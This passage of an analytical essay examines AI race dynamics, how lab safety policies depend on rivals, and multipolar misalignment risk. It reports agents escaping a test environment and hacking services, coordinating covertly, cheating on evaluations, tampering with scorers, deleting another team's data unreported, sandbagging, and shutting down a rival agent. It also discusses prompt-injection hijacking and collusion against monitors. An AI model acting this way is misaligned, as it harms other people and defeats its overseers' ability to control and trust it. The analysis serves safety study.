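Limited computing power could slow the leader down. Thousands of AI researchers can propose experiments, but each experiment needs chips, and OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as AI removes other limits. By August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent labor for every human workday. If most of these agents are left waiting for experiments to finish, better agents will add less to the leader's speed. That would help rivals with a similar number of chips, but not those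 with far fewer.

The length of the takeoff also matters. Tom Davidson's model, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. If AI's share of jobs rose steadily over the three years, a developer three months behind would trail by less than seven percentage points, and governments and competitors would have time to notice the change. But in the following year, three months would be at least a quarter of the time between human-level and significantly superhuman AI, and a leader that had kept its methods secret might be very hard to catch.

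Davidson's timetable therefore gives reason to expect several developers to enter the most dangerous period together, but less reason to expect them to still be close when it ends. For now, the forces narrowing the gaps among the top three companies still seem stronger than those widening them. The case for a decisive lead depends on one of these companies automating research well before the others, or on a government combining the companies.

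### What to look for by the end of 2028

Both possibilities should become easier to test within two years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of the year.

| What to observe | Evidence for a decisive lead | Evidence for continued close competition |
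|---|---|---|
| Time in first place | One developer leads for over six months while progress accelerates | The lead keeps changing hands every month or two |
| Speed of research | Outside reviewers find a much larger speed-up at one developer | Reviewers find similar speed-ups at several |
| Withheld models | Rivals have nothing comparable after six months | Rivals match them within weeks |
| New ideas | One developer's models produce most of them, and it keeps them secret | Rivals soon find the same ideas independently |
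| Computing power | One company or state project controls most of it | Several developers keep similar amounts |

Comparing developers' research speed and the models they withhold would be the most informative, but this needs more access than most developers now give. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. A similar assessment of OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the same date would do more to show whether one developer could still gain a decisive lead than another year of public leaderboards.

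If humans are still doing most of the research at the end of 2028, a close race will provide little more evidence about premise 2 than it does today.

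## How has competition affected what laboratories do about safety?

The multi-agent arguments include the prediction that if caution takes time and rivals are close behind, even an AI developer that wants to be careful will hurry, like the two developers in the earlier game. Several American companies have competed closely since early 2024, and their promises and decisions can be compared with this prediction.

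### How safety policies treat rivals

Leading developers publish safety policies that list dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards required for each. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now all take rivals into account in theirs.

The April 15, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has specified them.

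A section on marginal risk lets OpenAI lower its requirements in that area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released such a system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when it appeared.

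The argument for the clause is sensible, since refusing to help with a cyberattack protects few people if anyone can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model. But the minimum level of safeguards then depends on the least careful developer. If several companies used such a clause, each would assess only its own change, and changes that looked harmless individually could add up.

The argument is also much weaker for misalignment than for misuse. An attacker needs only one unguarded model, so a second adds little danger, but a misaligned system is dangerous whatever other companies have built. Suppose a careless developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster through misalignment and a careful one has a 0.5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2.5%, and it rises to about 4% if the careful developer relaxes to its rival's level. OpenAI's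 clause covers both misuse and misalignment, although its condition about overall risk should rule out relaxing safeguards against misalignment if the company applies it strictly.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) comes closer to making this distinction. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider whether similarly capable public models have few safeguards. Its test for models that could automate AI research does not list rivals' safeguards as a reason to release. For both kinds of risk, however, Google can judge its security against theft adequate if it matches that of comparable models. Google adds that some measures protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection."

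Anthropic made the largest change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy on February 24, 2026. The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem." If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations even if other developers don't.

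An appendix lists three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if needed |
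| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one rival's safety measures are weak or unknown. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but does not promise to. The gap in the table matters because the leading companies are so close together. The first commitment requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and Anthropic would rarely have had such evidence in 2026.

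The second commitment is a promise to be careful if everyone else is. Developers in a repeated game can avoid racing this way, but the commitment requires strong evidence that every relevant rival is being careful. If two developers adopted this rule, they could both be careful indefinitely, or each could wait for the other to go first.

### Did rivalry cause the changes?

An Anthropic executive gave competition as a reason for weakening the company's safety promise in February. According to Semafor, the executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

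Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful developers carry on, "has not yet arisen." This means the company gave up its unconditional promise because it expected a race. Its decision fits the two-developer game, in which neither developer needs to see the other hurry before hurrying itself.

Competition was probably not the only cause. Anthropic also found that specific lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid, and a promise to pause becomes harder to keep as models approach the level that would trigger it. Even a company with no competitors has investors who want revenue. A company can also use competition as an excuse, claiming that its rivals forced it into a decision that benefits it.

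Anthropic had loosened parts of its policy earlier without citing rivals. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. It also replaced a numerical safety margin in its testing rules with a more general requirement. These changes may have been improvements, but they also gave Anthropic more freedom, and readers can't tell from its own account which consideration mattered more.

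The evidence about OpenAI's testing is similarly ambiguous. The Decoder mentions reports from 2025 that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The timing fits the theory, because GPT-4 was the last model with a long lead. But OpenAI was also automating more of its tests, partly because it was releasing models more often. The shorter reviews may have been just as thorough, or OpenAI may have been hurrying to keep up with its rivals.

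### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The best test of whether a developer can slow down alone came in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. In August, OpenAI found that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and the training strengthens whatever scores well. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it studied smaller ones. It also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning that involves tools, for models above a certain capability. Staff must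 pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any development for safety reasons. Work on products and other research continued during the pause. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI released the model two days later, and Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the world the next day.

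A leading developer slowed down without an agreement and stayed near the front. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that no developer can slow down alone. But a typical lead lasted several weeks, so the developer could partially pause for two weeks without falling far behind. A six-month delay would have been a much harder choice, and no leading developer has tried one.

Governments caused other delays that year. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay the model's full release. Neither company chose these delays, so they provide no evidence about how cautious the companies are when governments don't intervene.

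The summer also revealed poor oversight at OpenAI. Its agents had worked together for months before the hack, leaving one another notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. OpenAI told reporters that it had closely monitored only its highest-risk work. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it. Haste could explain these failures, but so could the cost of monitoring or not foreseeing what the agents would do. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that it skipped a safeguard because of a competitor.

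### The July letter

The companies' staff believe the competitive pressure is real. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. It warns that automated AI research might advance faster than people can understand or control it, and describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

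The statement's signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Anthropic itself endorsed the statement, while OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future," according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

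John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. This could help if the only obstacle is that developers don't trust one another to slow down. If each would gain by racing even if the others slowed down, they need an enforceable penalty, which a letter can't provide.

### Amodei's September call and the antitrust suit

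In mid-September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was accelerating its own development and that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective." He thought that delaying critical capabilities by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment research.

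His plan had three steps, and each addresses a different part of the coordination problem:

1. **Outside evaluators** would work inside each company with access like an employee's, so that rivals and the public could trust its claims. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. **Companies in democratic countries** would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support.
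3. **Democratic governments** would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, since an agreement among American companies doesn't bind Chinese developers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, replied that "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk also doubted that research would slow, though he thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding models would limit misuse, but it would do little about a race inside the laboratories and could make that race harder for outsiders to see.

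Trust was a problem from the beginning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leader has more to gain than its rivals from an agreement that keeps everyone in their current positions, so Amodei's competitors have a reason to suspect his proposal even if he is sincere.

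Within days, on September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

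Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors because they often harm customers, as in the pricing experiments. An agreement to slow down would also delay better products, so its defenders would have to argue that the public gains more in safety than customers lose. An exemption may be hard to get. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about one in November, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

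### The November proposals

Legislation would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies that obey the same law don't need to agree with one another. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

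A law of this kind would provide the penalty that the two-developer game lacks, at least within the United States. It would not bind China, whose best models are perhaps three to seven months behind. If only American developers had to wait, and each wait delayed them by its full length, two waits would shrink their lead by four to six months. The real loss would probably be smaller, because developers could do other work while they waited, and Chinese companies learn partly from American releases, which would also come later. Still, every wait would make the next one harder to defend politically unless China adopted something similar.

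Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the proposals "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. His concern is reasonable because large developers can afford audits and evaluators more easily than small ones. A law enforced by the government would partly address Karpf's worry about companies regulating themselves, but it would not address Sacks's concern if the leading companies wrote the law. According to Amodei, however, the White House's own Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, which are part of his approach.

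### Can competition make developers more careful?

Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top." He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He thinks customers sometimes have the same effect. His account is plausible, since AI companies compete intensely for researchers, but he has an obvious interest in believing it.

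There is better evidence that safety practices spread. Anthropic introduced the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published one. OpenAI noted that its reports on capabilities and safeguards have a parallel in Anthropic's policy, and it credited Meta's policy for some of its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Such policies also helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union, and a developer cannot legally drop a practice that these laws require, even if a rival does. By May 2026, OpenAI was publishing a separate framework to show how its practices matched the legal requirements (OpenAI 2026).

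But some of the practices that spread are weaker. OpenAI's 2025 policy and the 2026 policies of Anthropic and Google all make some safety decisions depend on what rivals do. Anthropic and Google may have learned this from OpenAI, or each may have responded to the same pressure. Either way, all three companies now make weaker promises in this respect, while their testing and reporting have become more elaborate.

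Customers give developers another reason to invest in reliability. A company that gives an AI agent access to its computers wants one that follows instructions and doesn't damage anything. This incentive is strongest for faults that customers can notice. It is much weaker for faults such as behaving well only when watched, or serving the user by harming somebody else. Competition could therefore make products steadily more reliable without making developers careful enough about the risks that matter most.

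Spending on safety has grown in at least some areas, most clearly on OpenAI's monitoring, but total spending has grown quickly too. OpenAI's planned computing budget roughly tripled in 2026, so its safety budget could have tripled without becoming a larger share. The company's new safeguards also followed a public accident and a threshold in its own policy, so they are better evidence that visible failures make developers careful than that customers or competitors do. Three weeks after the pause was announced, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

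## Does misalignment remain the central problem when many developers share the frontier?

A defender of the misalignment-centered strategy can accept that several developers will reach advanced AI at about the same time, and that competition makes them hurry. Each developer is still building systems that might pursue goals their owners didn't intend, so more developers could mean more places for that to happen.

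### More developers, more chances to fail

Suppose each of *n* systems has a probability *p* of causing a disaster through misalignment, and the failures are independent. The chance that all of them avoid disaster is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, the risk from six systems is 26%. If six developers each build three generations of AI with the same risk, there are 18 systems, and the risk rises to about 60%.

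One developer's caution does not remove this risk. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript from their debate about takeoff, Yudkowsky imagines developers who notice that their AI has started avoiding actions they would detect as bad. They back off and try to align it, and he expects them to fail. If they then hold back, he predicts, "somebody else will proceed anyways." One careful leader might have been enough in the single-system picture, but with close rivals, alignment methods have to work for every developer that could cause a disaster, unless somebody stops the others.

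When developers pose unequal risks, the least careful one can account for most of the total. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a sixth has a 20% chance. The overall risk is about 24%. Halving the risk from each of the five careful developers lowers the total only to 22%, while halving the risk from the careless one lowers it to 14%. The money and effort an alignment method requires may therefore matter as much as how well it works, because a careless developer is unlikely to adopt one that requires a lot of either.

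### Could the others contain one failure?

A failure counted in this arithmetic need not become a catastrophe. If several developers have comparable AI and one system fails, the other developers can use theirs to detect it, defend against it and repair the damage. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a similar point in a 2014 essay. They thought multipolar outcomes were less exposed to a treacherous turn or any other single point of failure, though they weren't sure such outcomes were better overall.

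If each of *n* systems fails with probability *p*, and the others contain a failure with probability *c*, the total risk is roughly *n* × *p* × (1 − *c*) when *p* is small. That equals the risk from one uncontained system when *c* = 1 − 1/*n*. With six developers, containment has to succeed about five times in six to match the safety of a world with one developer whose system had the same *p*.

Whether other developers could contain a misaligned AI depends on the kind of failure. They could probably help track down an AI agent that was stealing money or computing time. They might be unable to reverse the harm from an engineered pandemic, even if all their own systems were perfectly aligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. It also has a separate category for "diffuse sandbagging," in which a model deliberately performs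 below its ability across many tasks. A model that did slightly worse safety research than it could, month after month, might never cause an event that anyone could contain.

Containment also requires that the other systems don't have the same flaw. Suppose each of six systems has a 5% chance of failing, and about half of that comes from a flaw that would affect all six. The chance of at least one failure is then about 17%, compared with 26% if failures were independent, but the chance that all six fail together rises from almost zero to 2.5%. Even if developers could contain every smaller failure, that 2.5% would remain. They could reduce it by finding the shared flaw or by training their systems in more varied ways, and both are alignment work.

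There is some evidence that models from different developers share a tendency to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to find hidden strings of text by solving cybersecurity tasks within set rules. All five broke the rules without being prompted to, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. OpenAI's models mostly searched the internet for answers or attacked systems outside the test, while Anthropic's mostly got around the restrictions of the test environment. Because their usual methods differed, a defense against one developer's models might not have stopped the other's.

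AISI also had to contain a failure of its own. It had accidentally made one task impossible, and a model tried to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. AISI thought the attempt might have worked against weaker security, which many organizations that use AI agents presumably have.

Failures would be easier to contain if misaligned systems had no consistent goal, because they would have no reason to keep working around defenses. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes a paper in which Anthropic researchers had models attempt the same problems many times, then separated errors that always went in the same direction from errors that varied between attempts. On harder tasks, a larger share of the error varied. The researchers concluded that advanced AI would sometimes cause industrial accidents but was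 less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

Kinne accepts the measurements but doesn't think they support this conclusion. The method compares the model's answers with a known correct one, so it can't assess behavior in open-ended work where no such answer exists. That seems right, and open-ended work is also where a hidden long-term goal would matter most.

### How much models differ

The least careful developer may be much less careful than the best. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing comparisons of how often AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and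 finished without reporting it. Other forms of cheating include tampering with the program that scores the task.

The results below combine figures from Gray Swan with others from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
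| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a model's developer does not reliably predict how it will behave.

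Most cheating on ordinary tasks does little damage, so these rates are not estimates of *p*. Gray Swan still considers such cheating a warning sign. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the company explains that training can reward a model for passing a check without doing the task, and that this habit can be a large source of misalignment. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment.

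Gray Swan also points out that agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities like those in the test. An agent that cheats 50.9% of the time would cheat about 51 times.

The differences are good news in one respect, because they suggest that developers can reduce cheating. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thought that training methods, including alignment training, had a substantial effect. If that is right, the developers whose models cheat most could reduce it a lot using methods that others already have.

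A model that does well on one test can do badly on another. Gray Swan also measured how often attackers could take control of an agent by hiding instructions in the material it read. Within 15 attacks, they succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica. Even an agent that was well aligned with its owner before the attack may do serious harm once hijacked.

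Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, argues that people who run an open-weight model themselves need it to be reasonably aligned by default. Its developer can't monitor what the model does on other people's computers or withdraw it. This matters for the many-chances argument because there could be far more groups running powerful AI than developing it.

### What outsiders can rule out

A low cheating rate does not show that a model is safe, since a model might behave better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its analysis that this may happen more often than the company believes. Asking the model is not a dependable check either. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

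Anthropic's report is one of the most detailed attempts by a developer to show that its models will not cause a catastrophe. It makes eight main claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment across all their behavior is very unlikely. Anthropic nevertheless raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one controlled test, where several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

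Outside reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, give METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July. But they think this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

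The review was fairly lightweight. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. Even so, this is the most worrying evidence for focusing on misalignment. If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capability, that reason will disappear as they improve, and METR's own measurements suggest they are improving quickly.

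Less is known about most other developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study covered one month, ending in mid-March. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers did not take part, although some of their models had the highest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests.

Therefore, nobody has a good estimate of *p* for even one leading developer. With six independent systems, a *p* of 0.5% gives a total risk of 3%, and a *p* of 20% gives 74%. The formula shows that the number of developers matters, but not whether the total risk is tolerable.

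### Would misaligned systems work together?

The hope for containment depends on other AI systems siding with people. Yudkowsky has argued that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, and that people could not take part. Systems with quite different goals might then behave like a single agent. Each might prefer a world divided among a few AIs to one in which people could shut it down. If so, many developers would offer little protection, and something close to premise 3 of the single-system picture would be true after all.

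Drexler gives the most detailed reply. He was considering whether people could safely use superintelligent question-answering systems that they didn't trust, by having some systems check the answers of others. Critics of this idea expected the systems to collude. Drexler argued that collusion is fragile, and listed conditions that make it easier or harder:

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
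|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | Collusion still works | Collusion fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to all | Made once, mostly hidden from the others |
| Knowledge of the situation | Everyone has it and knows the others do | Each system knows only its own part |

Drexler thinks developers would naturally choose the arrangements on the right. People who want good answers have reason to ask several different systems and to use different critics, any of which could expose a deception. They can use fixed copies with no memory of earlier problems, and give each system only the information its task requires.

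Having more critics can make deception much easier to catch. If each critic has an independent 20% chance of exposing a deceptive answer, the answer has an 80% chance of getting past one critic but only about an 11% chance of getting past ten. The benefit depends on the critics being different, since ten identical copies would do no better than one.

Drexler also answers the argument that advanced systems would collude because they reason alike, with each working out that others like it must exist and following a decision theory that leads them all to cooperate. He replies that systems clever enough to do this would also work out that there are systems unlike them, with different knowledge and with jobs as judges or competitors, and would therefore recognize that collusion was risky or impossible. He agrees with Christiano that the case for robust collusion relies on many implicit assumptions,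 and that nobody had yet stated them clearly enough to assess.

Drexler's reply is convincing for the arrangement he describes, in which people design the whole system and can check what a critic reports. It is less convincing for a market of AI agents with many owners. Agents in 2026 often keep notes, work together repeatedly and share an underlying model, all of which belong on the left side of his table. A takeover might also succeed without every system's help, because a single loyal AI can expose a false answer but may not be able to stop several others that control essential infrastructure.

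Anyone who expects collusion has to explain why a misaligned system would trust other misaligned systems more than it trusted people. A system that helped remove human control could then face a stronger AI with no laws to protect it. People could offer rewards for exposing a plot, although a system would have to believe they would keep their word. Mythos 5's treatment of its rival suggests that AI agents don't automatically take one another's side, even when they come from the same developer. Neither the argument for collusion nor the argument against it seems strong enough to justify relying on either outcome.

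The arguments about many chances and collusion are also strongest under opposite conditions. The more the systems differ, the more independent chances of failure there are, but the harder it should be for the systems to collude. A defender of the misalignment focus can rely on either argument, but counting both at full strength would exaggerate the danger.

### The 2014 case for working on fast takeoff

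Researchers could think a fast takeoff is unlikely and still spend most of their time preparing for one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that extra safety work would do more good in a fast takeoff because other people would do much less of it in that case.

They expected a slow takeoff to attract far more attention. As advanced AI visibly approached, public support for safety work might match or exceed support for work on climate change, and people might do hundreds of times as much safety work as they had before. Researchers would also know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. In a fast takeoff, the world would have to rely mostly on work done in advance.

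A simple calculation shows how this can outweigh probability. Assume logarithmic returns, so that each doubling of the total work brings the same benefit. The value of a small extra amount is then proportional to 1 divided by the work that others will do. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 20% chance and would get 1 unit of work, while a slow one has an 80% chance and would get 10:

- Extra work on the fast takeoff is worth 0.2 × 1/1 = 0.2.
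- Extra work on the slow takeoff is worth 0.8 × 1/10 = 0.08.

Work on the less likely scenario is worth two and a half times as much as work on the more likely one. With 10 units of work in the slow scenario, the fast one needs only a 9% chance of happening for work on it to be the better choice.

The slow scenario is four times as likely as the fast one, so the result reverses if it gets less than four times as much work. Yudkowsky gives a reason to think this could happen, though he wasn't discussing this calculation. He doubted Christiano's expectation that strange events before powerful AI would make everyone "freak out." He pointed out that Covid was a fairly smooth and visible crisis, yet governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed. If a slow takeoff only doubled the amount of safety work, extra work on it would be worth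 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4, twice the value of extra work on a fast one. Pessimism about society's response therefore weakens the case for concentrating on fast scenarios.

The 2014 argument also depends on logarithmic returns, an assumption that fails if alignment has to clear a threshold, as in the single-system picture. If reaching the threshold in a fast takeoff would take 20 units of work and people will do only one, a second unit achieves almost nothing. The argument works best if the fast scenario is neglected but people could still do enough work to change the outcome.

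Some work would help in both scenarios. In the example, work that was fully useful in both would be worth 0.28, more than specialized work. If making it general halved its usefulness in each, it would be worth 0.14, and specializing in the fast scenario would be better. Better ways to detect hidden goals might keep most of their value in both.

Even if takeoff is fast, other problems besides misalignment are worth preparing for. Governments would have little time to negotiate during a takeoff that lasted weeks, so any agreement or emergency plan would also have to exist beforehand. The argument for early work applies to anything people could not do later, including some work on coordination.

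Cotton-Barratt and Ord did not think the whole strategy should assume a fast takeoff. They wanted people to push toward a slow one where possible, and warned that strategic decisions could affect which kind happened. For example, an AI modeled on the brain might be hard to understand and control, which would be bad in a fast takeoff. But its opacity might also make it worse at improving itself, making a fast takeoff less likely. They also worried that drawing attention to the power of recursive self-improvement would encourage people to build systems capable of it. Several companies openly aim to automate AI research in 2026, so that worry seems well founded.

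### How safety effort is divided

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought AI safety researchers had already accepted the argument for working on fast scenarios but had perhaps given too little weight to making a slow takeoff more likely. This was their impression rather than a count, and the field was tiny in 2014.

Researchers later became less united about what they feared. In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed people working on AI safety and governance about scenarios ranging from a single superintelligence to war and misuse. Respondents disagreed considerably about which were most likely. But the survey measured beliefs, and people can work on a danger they consider unlikely, for the reasons Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave.

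Public safety tests give a more recent but indirect indication. Gray Swan divides its tests into nine risk areas:

- **Catastrophic risks:** chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
- **General risks:** security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias.

None of the nine specifically covers how AI agents affect one another. Gray Swan and Nvidia recently added 12 tests, which cover areas such as cybersecurity, data protection and bias, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The eight claims in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* likewise concern the company's own models and safeguards.

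These examples fit Critch's complaint that safety researchers neglected cooperation, but they are weak evidence about the field as a whole. A company that sells security testing will naturally test one model at a time. Researchers who study competition between developers may work in policy, economics or international relations, so a count of technical safety papers would miss their work. Research on collusion between AI systems would also be hard to classify, because it is about both misalignment and interaction.

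The examples also don't show that misalignment itself gets enough attention. Most of the nine areas concern misuse or product quality. Only loss of control, which includes the cheating test, is mainly about AI pursuing something its owner doesn't want.

### Necessary, sufficient, or most in need of extra work

People who call misalignment "the central problem" may mean that solving it is necessary for a good outcome, that solving it would be sufficient, or that it is the problem that most needs more work. The evidence for each claim is different.

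There is a strong case that alignment is *necessary* for the most capable systems. People could perhaps survive some misaligned ones if they had good defenses and enough trustworthy AI. But if all the leading systems shared a serious flaw, it is hard to see who would contain them. Having several developers lowers the requirement from perfection in every system to something like reliability in most of them, as long as the other systems can handle any failure that occurs.

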